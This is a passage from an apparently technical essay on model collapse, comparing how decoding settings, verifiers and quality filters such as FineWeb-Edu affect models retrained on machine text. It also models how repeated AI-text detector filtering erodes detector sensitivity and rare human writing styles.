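| Greedy choice | 82.7 | 1 | 90.2 | 3 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 11 | 88.9 | 3 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 25 | 23.7 | 24 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 48.4 | 70 | 19.0 | 57 |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 49.0 | 87 | 21.8 | 47 |
| Pure sampling | 58.6 | 100 | 14.8 | 92 |

Greedy decoding and beam search did by far the most damage. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, so their experiment combined the complete loss of human text with one of the most harmful decoding settings. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar pattern in pretraining, where replacing data degraded models faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

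Detectors work best on this very predictable text, so in these cases they catch the text that does the most harm. They do worse on text from pure sampling, where the harm depended on the model. For GPT-2, pure sampling was the most damaging of the four random methods, raising perplexity from 29 to 59, while top-k raised it to 48. For SmolLM2, it was the least damaging of the four, raising perplexity from 13.4 to 14.8, while top-k raised it to 19.0. A detector that misses text from pure sampling would therefore let through GPT-2's most harmful sampled text, but SmolLM2's least harmful.

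A likely explanation is that pure sampling passes on everything the model has learned, good and bad. GPT-2 gives too much probability to words that don't fit, and later generations learn from them. SmolLM2 predicts text much better, so sampling from its full distribution does little harm, whereas truncation removes rare words in every generation. If this is right, the untruncated text that detectors tend to miss should become less harmful as models improve, but two small models are not enough to establish that.

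The harm also depends on how it is measured. For GPT-2, a temperature of 0.9 gave the lowest final perplexity of any setting, but the diversity of the model's writing fell from 88 to 25. A curator who looked only at perplexity would judge this setting the safest, even though it was among the worst for diversity.

Drayson and colleagues found two kinds of damage when they mixed some human text back into the training data. With top-k sampling, GPT-2's texts became more predictable and more alike over the generations. With pure sampling, they became less predictable and more varied, and a growing number of passages were incoherent. A detector that labels predictable text as machine-written is suited to the first kind of damage but can miss the second completely.

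In the half-human mixture, the experiment's own detector recognised the machine text more easily as the models got worse. This suggests that a trained detector catches more of the text that has moved furthest from human writing, which is encouraging for curators. But the experiment included no chat models, whose writing differs from that of base models.

Some harmful errors barely affect the features that detectors rely on. If a fluent page gives the wrong date for a battle, correcting the date would hardly change the page's detector score, but it would change what the new model learns. Finding such pages requires checking their content.

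### Origin or quality?

If some machine text helps and some human text is useless, filtering by quality seems more sensible than filtering by origin. A detector's score is a poor measure of quality, since Garcés Arias and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two. Developers who make synthetic data usually rely on a verifier, a person or program that rejects bad outputs.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that a decent but imperfect verifier can prevent collapse. In one experiment, Llama 2 selected the best of its own outputs for a large pool of news articles, and a model trained on the selection outperformed the original, partly because it trained on more articles. But a model trained on mathematics did not become more accurate when it used beam search to choose among its own answers.

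*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that are repeatedly retrained on outputs that an imperfect verifier has accepted. In its linear model, the verifier accepts any example close enough to its own estimate of the right answer. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. A model that starts at 14 improves at first, because the verifier rejects its worst outputs, while a model that starts at 10.2 gets worse. Both end up near 11.

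A stricter verifier changes how fast the model moves but not where it ends up. Yi and colleagues found similar patterns outside the linear model. In one test, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it on its own output 40 times. The digits became sharper with a verifier and degraded badly without one. They also fine-tuned a small language model on news summaries. Their theory predicts that early gains level off, and may reverse, unless the verifier is unbiased.

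A quality filter for web pages is biased towards the kind of writing its designers value. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb. Llama 3 graded pages for educational value at primary and grade-school level, and a classifier trained on those grades selected the pages to keep. The table compares the perplexity of models trained on the two datasets (lower is better).

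| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in the "white" comparison group | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Quality filtering improved the model's predictions of academic writing but worsened its predictions of informal writing, especially African American English. Perplexity on African American English rose from 2.5 to 3.0 times that on the comparison tweets. The filter did not select text by origin, so a curator who replaces a detector with a quality filter may still lose the rare human styles that help prevent model collapse.

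This loss may not show up in benchmark scores. The FineWeb team chose the cutoff for FineWeb-Edu because it gave the best average score on a set of benchmarks, but a model can lose a dialect without scoring lower on exam-like questions. Some of the gain from a quality filter may also be misleading. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English and French models, found that some filters implicitly increase the share of leaked test questions in the training data.

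Rewriting pages does not seem to carry the same risk. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked rewritten web pages for sequences of ten tokens that also appeared in its benchmarks. In the worst configuration, only 0.057% of documents contained one.

The cost rule can use both quality and origin. A badly written machine page has a high c_FN, while a useful one may have a negative c_FN. A human page in a rare style has a high c_FP even if a quality filter scores it low. The curator would delete a page only if it was probably machine-written and likely to do harm. *From Collapse to Improvement* notes that researchers have not yet thoroughly evaluated filtering as a way to prevent collapse, and the same is true of this combined rule.

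### What repeated filtering selects for

Deleting flagged pages changes the kind of machine text in the training data as well as the amount. The machine text that remains is what the detector scored as most human. If later models learn to write like it, the same detector will catch less of their output.

Suppose half the machine text on the web is in style A, which a detector catches 90% of the time, and half is in style B, which it catches 10% of the time. Suppose also that the next models produce the two styles in the same proportions as the machine text left in their training data after filtering, and that their output replaces the earlier machine text on the web.

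| Round | Style A share of machine text | Share of machine text caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 1% | 11% |

The detector's sensitivity falls from 50% to 11% in two rounds, even though the detector hasn't changed and even if no one tries to evade it. A curator who used the first round's sensitivity to estimate the share of machine text in the third round would get a figure far too low.

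Yi and colleagues' result suggests that in an endless loop of this kind, the models would drift towards whatever the detector scores as most human, even where those scores are wrong. If rare words raise the score, for example, the surviving text would contain too many of them. Yi and colleagues also describe related work by Ferbach and colleagues, in which repeatedly selecting the highest-reward outputs makes a model lose its diversity.

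The effect should be weaker in real training, where new human text keeps arriving, developers change detectors, and old machine text stays on the web. Post-training also strongly influences how chatbots write, so filtering pretraining data may have little effect on the style of the text they later add to the web. The table therefore illustrates only the direction of the effect, since no experiment has measured its size over several generations of pretraining.

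If a detector wrongly flags 30% of the human-written pages in one style, filtering with it removes 30% of those pages from each new training set. The loss stays at 30% as long as people keep writing such pages. If models trained on the filtered data write most of the next generation's pages, the loss can compound, leaving 49% of the style's original share after two rounds and 34% after three.

Filtering can also corrupt the training data of later detectors. A pool might contain 800 human pages, 100 machine pages in style A and 100 in style B, with no human pages that resemble style B. Suppose the detector flags 90 pages in style A and 10 in style B. If a developer uses the flagged pages as machine examples and the rest as human examples, the new training set labels 90 of the 100 pages in style B as human. Even an ideal classifier trained on these labels would give a page in style B only a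 10% chance of being machine-written.

Testing the new detector on pages labelled the same way would not reveal the mistake, because the test would count its wrong answers as correct. To find it, the developer needs text whose origin is known without using a detector, such as human-written pages saved before 2022 and new text generated by known models.
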